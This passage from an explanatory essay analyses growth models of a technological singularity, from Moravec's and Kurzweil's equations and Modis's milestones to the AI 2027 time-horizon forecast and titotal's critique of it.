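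The programmer Hal Finney, whom Hanson quotes in *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999), objected to a different step. He doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to total computing power, given diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating more and more computers and people. How much this matters depends on how computing power V grows with knowledge W. Suppose the pace of discovery rises only as a power p of computing power, with p below 1. If V = exp(W), any positive p still gives a singularity, but if V = W², the singularity disappears once p falls to one half, where quadrupling computing power doubles the pace of discovery. Finney's objection therefore matters mainly for the weaker links between knowledge and computing power, which Moravec himself considered more realistic.

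In 1999 Moravec couldn't solve the cases between V = W and V = W². Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, did so for a quantity X that starts at 1. If

dX/dt = X(1 + ln X), then X = exp(e^t − 1),

a double exponential with no singularity. If the logarithm is squared,

dX/dt = X(1 + (ln X)²), then X = exp(tan t),

which is infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.57.

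Both equations are easier to solve using Y = ln X, whose slope is the growth rate of X. The first becomes dY/dt = 1 + Y, so Y = e^t − 1. The second becomes dY/dt = 1 + Y², so Y = tan t. At t = 1, X is still larger in the first solution, the double exponential, at 5.6 compared with 4.7, because squaring the logarithm makes it smaller while it is below 1. At t = 1.5, X is 33 in the first solution and more than 1.3 million in the second.

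### From a curve to its feedback law

The same substitution gives the feedback law behind any of the curves. Since ln A rises at the rate g, the change in g for each unit of ln A is the change in g per unit of time, divided by g:

dg/d(ln A) = (dg/dt)/g.

On the double exponential, dg/dt = bg, and dividing by g leaves b. This gives the rule already met with the Gompertz curve, now with b positive:

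g = g₀ + b ln(A/A₀).

On the exponential-plus curve, dg/dt = a, so dg/d(ln A) = a/g. Multiplying both sides by g gives g dg = a d(ln A), and adding up from the start gives (g² − g₀²)/2 = a ln(A/A₀), or

g² = g₀² + 2a ln(A/A₀).

Here each doubling of capability adds the same amount to the square of the growth rate, so each doubling adds less to the rate than the one before. In hyperbolic growth, by contrast, each doubling multiplies the rate by the same factor.

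| Curve | dg/dt | dg/d(ln A) | Feedback law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0 | 0 | g = g₀ |
| Exponential-plus | a | a/g | g² = g₀² + 2a ln(A/A₀) |
| Double-exponential | bg | b | g = g₀ + b ln(A/A₀) |
| Hyperbolic | (r − 1)g² | (r − 1)g | g = g₀(A/A₀)^(r−1) |

For example, if all three accelerating curves start at a growth rate of 10% a month, and that rate initially rises by one percentage point a month, then after one doubling of capability the growth rate is 15% a month on the exponential-plus curve, 17% on the double exponential and 20% on the hyperbola. After ten doublings, it is 39%, 79% and 10,240%. Plotted against the number of doublings, the growth rate forms a flattening curve for exponential-plus growth, a straight line for the double exponential and an ever steeper curve for the hyperbola.

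However, a feedback law can fit the data even if there is no feedback. The exponential-plus and double-exponential laws came from specifying how g changes over time, without assuming that capability causes anything. A rate that rises because outside funding rises every year can follow exactly the same curve as one that rises because better AI does better research.

Double-exponential growth responds differently to disruptions depending on whether its growth rate is tied to the calendar or to capability. Suppose A starts growing at 10% a month, with b = 0.1, and reaches 10 at month 12. If a one-off discovery doubles A at month 6, calendar-tied growth takes A to about 20 at month 12. Capability-tied growth takes it to 36, because the discovery also speeds up later growth. After a six-month pause, calendar-tied growth would resume at the higher rate scheduled for that date, while capability-tied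 growth would resume at the rate it had when it stopped.

Sandberg questions the assumption, in a model by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, that computing resources grow by a fixed percentage a year regardless of changes in knowledge. This assumption leads to double-exponential growth. Sandberg notes that if knowledge also increased the resources, there would be a finite-time singularity.

### The integral test for a singularity

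The feedback laws are special cases of dA/dt = f(A), where f is any function that is positive for all A ≥ A₀. Ord uses the integral of 1/speed to give a single test for all of them. A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ to infinity is finite.

The table shows the results of the test for several laws. Every row starts at A₀ = e (about 2.718), so that ln A₀ is 1 and the initial growth rate is about 1 per unit of time. The second column gives the time needed to reach any level A.

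| f(A) | Time to reach A | Time to 1,000 | Time to 10^80 | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ln A − 1 | 5.9 | 183 | never |
| A√(ln A) | 2(√(ln A) − 1) | 3.3 | 25 | never |
| A ln A | ln(ln A) | 1.9 | 5.2 | never |
| A(ln A)² | 1 − 1/ln A | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1 |
| A^1.001 | 1,000(e^(−0.001) − A^(−0.001)) | 5.9 | 167 | 999 |

The first three rows are exponential, exponential-plus and double-exponential growth. Their times increase without limit as A increases, though extremely slowly for A ln A, while the times in the last two rows approach fixed dates.

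Counting doublings shows which kinds of growth lead to a singularity. If the growth rate is proportional to the number of doublings so far, as it roughly is for A ln A, successive doublings take times proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the total time grows without limit. If the rate is proportional to the square of that number, the times shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to about 1.64. A singularity therefore requires the growth rate to rise somewhat faster than the number of doublings. Moravec found that multiplying A ln A by ln(ln A), and then by further nested logarithms, gives triple and quadruple exponentials, which remain finite at any finite time. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 produces a singularity.

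Measuring capability on a logarithmic scale doesn't change the test's result. In Moravec's computers-only model, V is hyperbolic and W, its logarithm, rises much more slowly, but both become infinite at the same time. Ord points out that such a change of scale can determine whether growth counts as superexponential but can't create or remove a singularity.

The test also limits what a forecaster can learn from measurements. Any finite range of A takes a finite time to cross, so whether the integral is finite depends on the unobserved part of f, from today's capability to infinity. If doubling capability has so far more than doubled the speed of progress, Ord treats this as some evidence for a coming explosion, but it can't confirm one, because f could still fall to zero at a higher level of capability and growth would stop there.

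### Is growth without a singularity a knife-edge?

Economists call exponential growth a knife-edge in the family dA/dt = kA^r because it requires r to be exactly 1. Growth is slower than exponential if r is 0.999 and reaches a singularity if r is 1.001. Ord writes that superexponential growth without a singularity seems to be "on the edge of the edge of the knife". Growth of this kind occurs when dA/dt is proportional to A ln A, which for large A lies between A and every power of A above 1.

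This argument depends on allowing only power laws. Someone who picks r at random from a continuous range will never get A ln A, because it isn't a power law. Ord argues that we don't know the form of f, and that a reasonable forecaster should give some probability to A ln A. It could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to ln A, because they benefit only weakly from one another's work. Ord later found that Kurzweil had made a similar argument about the value of networks.

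Ord still considers the zone narrow, since duplicated work or ideas that get harder to find could push growth out of it. (His later argument about the length of each improvement cycle widens it considerably.) Over a realistic range, though, a small push may have no visible effect. If these obstacles reduce A ln A to A^0.99 ln A, growth is slower than exponential in the long run, but the growth rate keeps rising until A reaches about 10^43. With A^0.8 ln A, the growth rate starts to fall once A passes about 150.

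Singularities can be just as remote. Under A^1.001, the growth rate doesn't double until A has increased by a factor of about 10^301. In the table, this law takes nearly as long as a plain exponential to reach 10^80, whereas A ln A, which has no singularity, reaches it more than thirty times sooner. Whether a law has a singularity matters for its long-run behavior, but is a poor guide to growth over the next few doublings.

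The model in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) shows how much the outcome depends on the law relating the speed of progress to AI performance, A. People design AI until it reaches human level, which the example puts at 100 times the starting level, and AI then takes over the design work. With performance doubling every 18 months, the human phase lasts ten years. If the speed of progress is then proportional to A², the singularity follows 2.2 years later. With an exponent of 1.1 and the same growth rate at the takeover, it takes about 22 years, and with A ln A it never happens. When A reaches infinity under the A² law, it has about tripled since the takeover under the other two, to 305 times the starting level with A ln A and 287 times with the exponent of 1.1. The ten years of exponential growth before the takeover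 fit all three laws equally well.

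## Kurzweil's double exponential for computing power

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, offered his double exponential as a description of the past, whereas Moravec's equations explored what might happen in the future. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots the instructions per second per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale the points curve upwards, so growth had been faster than exponential. Kurzweil estimated that computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

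Kurzweil explains the pattern with two feedback loops. Engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, which gives exponential growth. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on developing it, which adds what he calls a second level of exponential growth. Progress in any single method of computing follows an S-shaped curve and eventually levels off, and another method takes over. Kurzweil counts five methods so far: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

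### Knowledge, computing power and spending

The appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), turns the two loops into equations. V is computing power per dollar, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. The first version of the model is

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V,

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Better knowledge gives proportionally better computers, and better computers add to knowledge proportionally faster. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially at the constant rate c₁c₂.

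Since the historical points curved upwards, Kurzweil added a third quantity, N, for the resources that society spends on computing. He assumed that N grows exponentially too:

N = c₃e^(c₄t).

New knowledge now depends on all the computing in use, which is spending multiplied by computing power per dollar:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W.

The growth rate of W is everything in front of it on the right, and it rises by a fixed percentage a year. The solution is the double exponential

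W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)],

where W₀ is a constant. V is proportional to W and follows the same curve. All the acceleration comes from N. If spending levelled off, growth would go back to a plain exponential.

Kurzweil had solved the same equation incorrectly in the 2001 essay. His answer has the form V = a(b^(ct))^(dt), which simplifies to a × b^(cdt²) because raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents. This is exponential-plus growth, though Kurzweil called it a double exponential. The appendix has the correct solution.

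### If spending responds to knowledge

Kurzweil's own statement of the law supports Sandberg's objection that spending should respond to knowledge. Kurzweil writes that people spend more on computing because it has become more cost-effective, but the equations leave out this feedback.

Letting knowledge raise spending changes the type of curve. Suppose knowledge, W, starts at 1 and initially grows at 50% a year, while spending initially grows at 5% a year. In Kurzweil's version, the 5% rate is fixed from outside. In the alternative, spending is W^0.1, so each doubling of knowledge raises it by 7%. After ten years, knowledge has grown 657-fold in Kurzweil's version and 1,024-fold in the alternative. At twenty years, it has grown 29 million-fold in Kurzweil's version and is infinite in the alternative. The alternative follows dW/dt = 0.5W^1.1, which reaches infinity in finite time because the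 exponent is above 1.

Sandberg writes that any positive feedback from knowledge to resources would have this effect. That is true if spending rises as any positive power of knowledge. But the claim is slightly too strong as a general rule, because if spending rose only with the logarithm of knowledge, dW/dt would be proportional to W ln W and growth would stay double-exponential.

### The network argument

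Kurzweil's second derivation has a logarithm of this kind and needs no outside timetable. He first considered setting dW/dt equal to C^W, for a constant C above 1, or to a power of W above 1, both of which lead to a singularity. He rejected these laws because infinite knowledge seemed impossible with finite matter and energy, and because the trends to date matched a double exponential. The law he settled on was

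dW/dt = W + W ln W.

The appendix gives the solution as W = exp(e^t), which solves dW/dt = W ln W. With the extra W term, the solution that starts at 1 is exp(e^t − 1), as Moravec had found. The two differ only by a constant factor of e, so growth is double exponential despite the error.

The logarithm comes from an argument about networks. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed that the value of a network with n users is proportional to n². Kurzweil thought this was an overstatement, because doubling the size of the internet makes it more useful to each user but not twice as useful. He took the value to each user to be proportional to log n, which makes the value of the whole network proportional to n log n. When a network grows from one million users to two million, its value to each user rises by 5% under Kurzweil's rule and by 100% under Metcalfe's.

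The choice between n² and n log n matters because Kurzweil applies the rule for a network's value to the growth of knowledge. Metcalfe's n² would give dW/dt = W², which has a finite-time singularity, while n log n gives dW/dt = W ln W, which doesn't. The appendix doesn't show that knowledge follows the same rule as a network. A new idea may combine with a small share of existing ideas or with many of them, and that share would have to shrink in proportion to (ln W)/W to produce W ln W.

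In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil said he found it difficult to justify, on theoretical grounds, knowledge growing at a rate proportional to a power of itself greater than 1. This is the closest he comes to answering Sandberg's objection, although he said it earlier. His appeal to finite resources is weak because they also rule out an endless double exponential. On the curve he fitted to computing, $1,000 would buy one calculation per second for every atom in the observable universe by 2122. He accepts that physical limits will matter within a couple of centuries, so he already treats his curve as valid only for a time. A hyperbola could also be valid for a time, as Sandberg points out in reply to economists who reject growth models because they end in a singularity.

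### The fitted curve and its dates

Kurzweil's formula for the twentieth-century machines gives S, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00).

The curve has a floor of 10^−11. Computing power was 6 powers of ten above the floor in 1900 and 20.4 in 2000, so the number of powers of ten above the floor grows by a factor of 3.4 each century, or 1.2% a year. The growth rate of S rises at the same 1.2% a year, which gives the following values.

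| Year | Doubling time (years) | Calculations per second per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 4.1 | 10^−5 |
| 1950 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 2000 | 1.2 | 2.5 × 10^9 |
| 2023 | 0.91 | 1.1 × 10^16 |
| 2026 | 0.88 | 1.1 × 10^17 |
| 2049 | 0.66 | 1.4 × 10^26 |

The acceleration is mild, since the growth rate takes 57 years to double. Kurzweil makes a much stronger claim about technology as a whole, writing that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade.

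Kurzweil dated his forecasts by comparing this curve with the capacity of the human brain, which he put at 10^16 calculations per second in 2005. He projected that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one brain around 2023, that one cent would buy it around 2037, and that $1,000 would buy the power of ten billion brains around 2049. These dates depend little on the estimate of the brain's capacity. The 2001 essay used a figure twice as high and gave the same years. Kurzweil also estimated that simulating every neuron in detail might take 10^19 calculations per second, a thousand times more, but this moves the first date only to 2031.

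The fit also lets us check the first derivation, in which the growth rate of computing power is proportional to spending. If that rate rises by 1.2% a year, spending must have risen by 1.2% a year too. Kurzweil put the resources available for computation at about $1 trillion a year in 2005. Counting back at 1.2% a year gives nearly $280 billion in 1900, when the most advanced machines were census tabulators. Actual spending must have grown many times faster, so each extra dollar bought much less acceleration than the model assumes. The curve may still fit the machines, but the first derivation doesn't explain it unless returns to research diminish steeply.

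### What $1,000 of AI chips buys

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measured the performance per dollar of AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It multiplied each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number, to put chips built for different formats on one scale. On average, a dollar bought 5.6 × 10^11 of these bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 by the end of 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. Dividing by 16 converts the figures to operations on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI.

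| Date | Kurzweil's curve, per $1,000 | AI chips, 16-bit, per $1,000 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 3.5 × 10^13 | about 300-fold |
| End of 2025 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 8.8 × 10^13 | about 1,250-fold |

The level measured in early 2023 was the one Kurzweil's curve projected for 2015, so chips were about eight years behind his projection. By late 2025 they were nearly ten years behind, at the level projected for 2016.

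No reasonable change of measure closes the gap. Counting 4-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones still leaves a shortfall of about 300-fold at the end of 2025. The best chip in the data, Google's TPU v6e, has a 16-bit shortfall of about 490-fold, even though Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays to have it made. US consumer prices have not quite doubled since 2000, so adjusting for inflation would shrink the gap by a factor of less than two. Epoch AI's figures also overstate the computing power a dollar buys, because they use peak performance from specification sheets and exclude the price of the rest of the server. AI chips are the right comparison because Kurzweil's figures for 2000 onwards assumed neural-network calculations, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor.

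The gap is still widening. Performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year over the three years, doubling every 1.7 years, while Kurzweil's curve grows by 120% a year in 2026. Epoch AI (2026) still gave 49% as its current figure in November. At that rate, $1,000 would buy 10^16 16-bit operations per second around 2038 instead of 2023, or between 2035 and 2041 within Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

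Three years of data are too few to tell whether the growth rate is rising. Progress was nearly flat until mid-2024, then rose to roughly one doubling a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The second half of the period, taken alone, roughly matches Kurzweil's pace. The shortfall in the level is better evidence because it has built up over more than two decades.

The LessWrong post *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, however, adds a consumer graphics card from 2023 to Kurzweil's chart and finds the old trend essentially unbroken. The chart's scale makes a large shortfall easy to miss, even one that would matter to someone buying computers. The curve climbs 21 powers of ten from 1900 to 2023, and a 300-fold shortfall is two and a half of them, or about an eighth of the chart's height.

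### The 2024 book

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil describes the same history, now charted from 1939 to 2023, as exponential growth that forms a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale. In 2001 he had emphasized that the line was not straight. He now gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, which was his old formula's figure for 1992.

The book reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, whereas the formula implies about 220,000 times as much by 2023. In the formula, the doubling time also falls from almost fourteen months to eleven over those years, but an 11,200-fold gain in 18 years means a doubling every sixteen months on average.

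Kurzweil's figures still show a little acceleration. He calculates that a dollar buys 1.6 trillion times as much computing as it did in 1959. Without the gain since 2005, that implies a doubling every 20 months between 1959 and 2005, compared with every 16 months since. The formula gives 18 months and 12 months for the same periods. The averages from his figures depend on the machines at the ends of each period, so the four-month difference is not strong evidence of a trend.

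Kurzweil still expects that by 2029 an AI will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by text. He still dates the Singularity, by which he means people merging with AI and multiplying their intelligence millions of times, to 2045. He stresses that "Singularity" is a metaphor and that no rate of change will become infinite.

The hardware shortfall is weak evidence against the 2029 date, because the amount of computing AI developers use depends on how much they are willing to spend as well as on its price. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, much faster than performance per dollar. Most of the increase therefore came from buying more chips and running them for longer.

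### One acceleration or a continuing one

A growth rate can be higher at the end of a century than at the beginning without having risen throughout. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001) estimates that computing improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War. From 1940 to 2001, performance grew by an average of 55% a year, doubling every 1.6 years. On Kurzweil's curve, by contrast, computing power per dollar rose more than 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940.

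If Nordhaus is right, growth in computing power accelerated greatly only once, around the time electronics replaced mechanical calculation, and the average pace since 2023 is close to the average for 1940 to 2001. A smooth accelerating curve drawn through a slow period and then a fast one will keep accelerating after the data end, whether or not growth in computing power does.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) statistically tested the rival curves in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They used six measures of progress in storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century, and kept only the record-breaking machines. They fitted four curves to each measure: a plain exponential, a double exponential, a hyperbola, and two exponentials joined at a breakpoint estimated from the data.

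The plain exponential failed on all six measures, so Kurzweil was right that growth over the whole period had been faster than exponential. The other three curves were too close together for Nagy and colleagues to choose between them. On a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra constants, the joined exponentials did best on five of the six measures, and the double exponential did worse than the hyperbola on four. Nagy and colleagues didn't consider this ranking settled. They thought the joined exponentials would probably predict badly, because a model that allows one break gives no reason to rule out another.

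This result removes one of Kurzweil's two reasons for preferring the double exponential to a hyperbola, because the trends fit a curve with a singularity about as well as they fit the double exponential. His remaining reason is that matter and energy are finite.

### The dispute over milestones

Kurzweil's broader claim, that the overall pace of progress doubles every decade, rests partly on a list of turning points in cosmic and human history. The physicist Theodore Modis, who became one of Kurzweil's sharpest critics, compiled the list. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) describes gathering 302 events from 15 timelines and grouping them into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important and that a milestone's importance is the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. Under these assumptions,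 shorter gaps between milestones mean faster change.

Modis acknowledges several weaknesses in the list. Only twelve of the timelines were independent. One had no dates, so he supplied them himself, another consisted of his own guesses, and a third came from a biology professor's class assignment. He also suggests that the acceleration could be an illusion, because people remember recent events better than distant ones.

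Even if the list of milestones is sound, the forecast depends on which curve is fitted to it. Modis fitted an exponential and an S-curve to the amount of change at each milestone, and the S-curve fitted only slightly better. The S-curve put the next milestones in 2033 and 2078. The exponential put them in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with one every six days by 2022 and infinite change within a year after that. Modis calls this second fit exponential, but the change grows by a fixed percentage per milestone, not per year. Each gap between milestones is a little less than half as long as the one before, so growth in calendar time is hyperbolic.

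In a later update in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis notes that the exponential had predicted three milestones by 2018 and that none had appeared. Kurzweil's reading of the list does no better on this test. If the pace doubles every decade and the years from 1950 to 1995 contained one milestone, there should have been about eight more by 2026. But the test requires someone to decide what counts as a milestone, and deciding whether modern AI belongs beside the printing press takes the same kind of judgement that produced the list.

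Modis also objects, more generally, that natural growth always follows an S-curve, which looks exponential only in its early part. According to Modis, Kurzweil agrees that his trends will eventually flatten but expects this to happen after the Singularity, too late to matter. Kurzweil also argues that when one technology levels off, another takes over. Modis replies that a chain of small S-curves forms a larger one, which also levels off.

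Modis also concluded, from cases including US oil production and the number of transistors on a chip, that a trend that has begun to affect society seriously has at most a 14-fold rise left. Computing power per dollar has already risen by more than that. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 chip is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016.

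## AI 2027 and its successor: doubling times that shrink by a fixed share

Modis's exponential fit shortened each gap between milestones by a fixed share. In April 2025, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) applied a gentler form of this rule to a measurable quantity, the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. It forecast when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, 30 times faster and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies per human research engineer. The forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, in which an AI company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence during 2027.

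### METR's time horizon

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of software tasks and gives AI systems the same tasks. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. A system with a one-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that take people an hour, though it may need only minutes for each. The 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about a fifth as long. Horizons are given in working time, so a month is 160 hours and a year is 2,000.

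METR's first report, in early 2025, found that since 2019 the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months and the 80% horizon every seven and a half months. From 2024 onwards the doubling time was only three and a half months, but that figure rested on few data points.

The people who supplied the timings would score a horizon of only about 90 minutes, because they too fail more often at longer tasks. An AI with a 90-minute horizon may therefore already match them at many tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed about how much longer a superhuman coder's horizon would have to be. Jurkovic's median was an 80% horizon of one and a half months. Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. He set it higher because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and feedback that real projects often lack.

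### Three options for the doubling time

The forecast starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which METR had measured for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a doubling time of 4.5 months as of March 2025. It then considers three cases, in which each doubling takes the same time as the one before, 10% less or 10% more. Lifland gave these cases probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%.

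The table shows how many months each option takes to reach the two thresholds, using the median starting values and leaving out all other adjustments.

| Each doubling takes | To 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | To 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | 29 | 37 |
| the same time | 45 | 73 |
| 10% more time | 71 | 168 |

Lifland's threshold is 83 times as high as Jurkovic's. Reaching it takes more than two years longer if the doubling time is constant, but less than eight months longer if each doubling is shorter than the last.

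The forecast adds about four months for making the coder fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies' internal systems are ahead of their released ones. Progress in the forecast also speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. By the time a superhuman coder arrives, Jurkovic expected AI to be multiplying the pace of algorithmic progress by 5.5, and Lifland by 8.5. This feedback applies to all three options, so even the "exponential" one accelerates. This method gave both forecasters a median of 2027. Their overall medians, which also drew on a second model and on factors outside both models, were 2028 for Jurkovic and 2030 for Lifland.

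### Infinitely many doublings in 40 months

Suppose the first doubling takes D months and each later one is a share q shorter than the one before. The first n doublings then take

t = D + D(1 − q) + D(1 − q)² + … = (D/q)[1 − (1 − q)^n].

As n grows, (1 − q)^n shrinks to zero, so the total never exceeds D/q. With D = 4 months and q = 10%, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. With the forecast's D of 4.5 months, they fit into 45 months, which puts the singularity in December 2028.

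To find the curve, call that limit t∗ and rearrange the sum to get (1 − q)^n = 1 − t/t∗. After n doublings the horizon is A = A₀ × 2^n, and eliminating n gives

A = A₀(1 − t/t∗)^(−p), with p = ln 2/[−ln(1 − q)].

This is a power of 1/(t∗ − t), so growth is hyperbolic. At q = 10%, p is about 6.6, and the feedback law behind the curve, dA/dt = kA^r, has r = 1.15. Each doubling of the horizon raises its growth rate by only 11%, whereas in Solomonoff's model, doubling the research community eventually doubles the community's growth rate. The curve looks mild for a long time. The horizon starts at 15 minutes in March 2025 and reaches nearly two hours after a year, about 16 hours by the end of 2026, nine months by the end of 2027 and about 6,800 years by September 2028.

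Doubling times can keep shrinking without adding up to a finite total. Under the feedback laws given earlier, the nth doubling time eventually falls as 1/√n in exponential-plus growth and as 1/n in double-exponential growth. The total time for n doublings therefore grows without limit, roughly in proportion to √n in the first case and ln n in the second.

The next table shows how many months each curve takes to complete a given number of doublings. For every accelerating curve, the first doubling takes 4 months and the second takes 3.6.

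| Doublings | Hyperbolic | Double-exponential | Exponential-plus | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.84 | 10.87 | 10.90 | 12 |
| 10 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 40 |
| 20 | 35 | 44 | 48 | 80 |
| 40 | 39 | 63 | 77 | 160 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 172 | 492 | 4,000 |

After three doublings, the accelerating curves are less than two days apart. After ten, enough to pass Jurkovic's threshold, they are about three months apart. The choice of curve matters far more for Lifland's ten years, and most of all for anyone who treats the date of the singularity as meaningful.

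That date is also very sensitive to q. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a shrinkage of 15% per doubling puts the date in September 2027, and a shrinkage of 5% puts it in September 2032.

### Why each doubling might be easier

Lifland and Jurkovic's main argument for shrinking doubling times is that long tasks resemble one another more than short ones do. A person who can carry out a one-month project already knows how to plan, keep track of the work and correct mistakes, and needs little more to carry out a two-month project. The step from one day to two seems larger. They were unsure whether this would hold for AI systems, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. They also cited METR's data, which showed faster doubling since 2024.

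Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a mechanism by which doubling times could shrink on software tasks whose results are easy to check. An AI that notices its mistakes and recovers from them can keep going indefinitely, so beyond some point extra length adds little difficulty. Redwood Research thinks time horizons on these tasks have already entered the accelerating regime. The argument is weaker for work in which mistakes stay hidden, because nothing prompts the AI to go back and fix them.

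A more abstract argument supports the singularity itself. If AI systems will one day outperform people at tasks of every length, their horizon will then have no upper limit. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes the successor to the AI 2027 model, concludes from this that the trend must reach infinity in finite time. The infinity comes from the scale used to measure the horizon, and nothing physical becomes infinite when AI systems reach that point.

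METR's scale, however, records an AI's own success rate, whether or not people would do better. As long as that rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, the horizon stays finite, and the same is true of METR's human participants. Lifland and Jurkovic raised this objection to their own argument in a footnote, but added that very large finite horizons would still lend some support to acceleration. Even if the horizon is defined by comparison with humans, the argument bears only on the endpoint. Horizons could double at a steady pace for years and then jump, and the argument gives no reason for each doubling to take 10% less time than the last.

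### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) published the most detailed criticism of the forecast, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal worked out the equation behind the superexponential option, which the forecast had described only in words, and showed that the date when the horizon becomes infinite depends on neither the starting horizon nor the threshold. An AI with a horizon of one nanosecond in 2025 would still pass a threshold of a trillion years before the end of 2029. When a Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

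Lifland later replied that a forecaster who lowered the starting horizon that far should also lower the probability of acceleration, because the case for acceleration is stronger at long horizons. That is reasonable advice for using the model, but the original code didn't make the adjustment. It also gave the 10% no range of uncertainty, although few inputs affect the result as much.

Using METR's 11 data points, titotal fitted two curves. The first was the forecast's hyperbola with its constants free to vary. In the best fit, the first doubling took 4.6 months and each later one took 8.4% less time than the one before. The second curve, which titotal called "quadexp", has a quadratic in its exponent, so it is exponential-plus growth. Both curves have three constants, and the difference in fit was negligible. By 2030 the hyperbola is infinite, while the exponential-plus curve gives a time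 horizon of a few months.

The curves the forecast actually used fitted worse than either. Once titotal added the speed-up from AI research, the median superexponential curve didn't match the historical data at all. When run backwards, the speed-up formula also implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic progress by between 3% and 30%.

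titotal also asked what could cause the late doublings. Near the end of the curve, the horizon goes from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks, before counting any help from AI researchers. Computing power, data and staff would hardly change in that time, and five weeks is short for training a new model. (Ord's model, discussed later, builds in a minimum length for each cycle.) This objection is hard to answer for the last stretch of the curve. It has less force at Jurkovic's threshold, where a doubling still takes about a month and a half.

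A separate problem was a graph the AI 2027 team had circulated, which didn't come from the timelines model. Its caption said each doubling took 15% less time than the last, instead of 10%. The graph also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because the team thought their horizons were too short to be meaningful, but it included GPT-3.5, whose horizon was 8 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for GPT-3. Team members had posted comparisons of new models' results with this curve as weak evidence for the forecast.

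### What the forecasters changed

Lifland replied in the comments on the critique, also on behalf of Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of AI 2027. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed that the graph was not representative. Lifland explained that the 15% was a rough way to include the effect of AI research and to reach a superhuman coder at about the right time for the story. On a correct graph, the new models would have been slightly above the predicted trend instead of on it.

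They also withdrew one argument for acceleration. They had argued that because companies were releasing models sooner after training than before, true progress was speeding up more than the public record showed. titotal pointed out that this implies the opposite. If older models were released longer after training, the real gaps between models were longer than the gaps between their release dates, and recent growth was slower than those dates suggest.

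Lifland and Kokotajlo still disagreed with titotal about the curve. They conceded that their choice of function was fairly arbitrary, but found titotal's alternative less plausible if growth does accelerate. Lifland also said that even without any built-in acceleration of horizons, the model put the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10%.

Lifland had revised the model in May, partly in response to other comments. In the revision, horizon growth accelerates from the start in only 25% of simulations, and the chance that acceleration has begun rises as horizons lengthen. The shrinkage per doubling now varies between simulations. Lifland's median from the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to February 2029. A better treatment of diminishing returns to software research added 13 months, and the new schedule for acceleration added five.

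### Effective compute instead of the calendar

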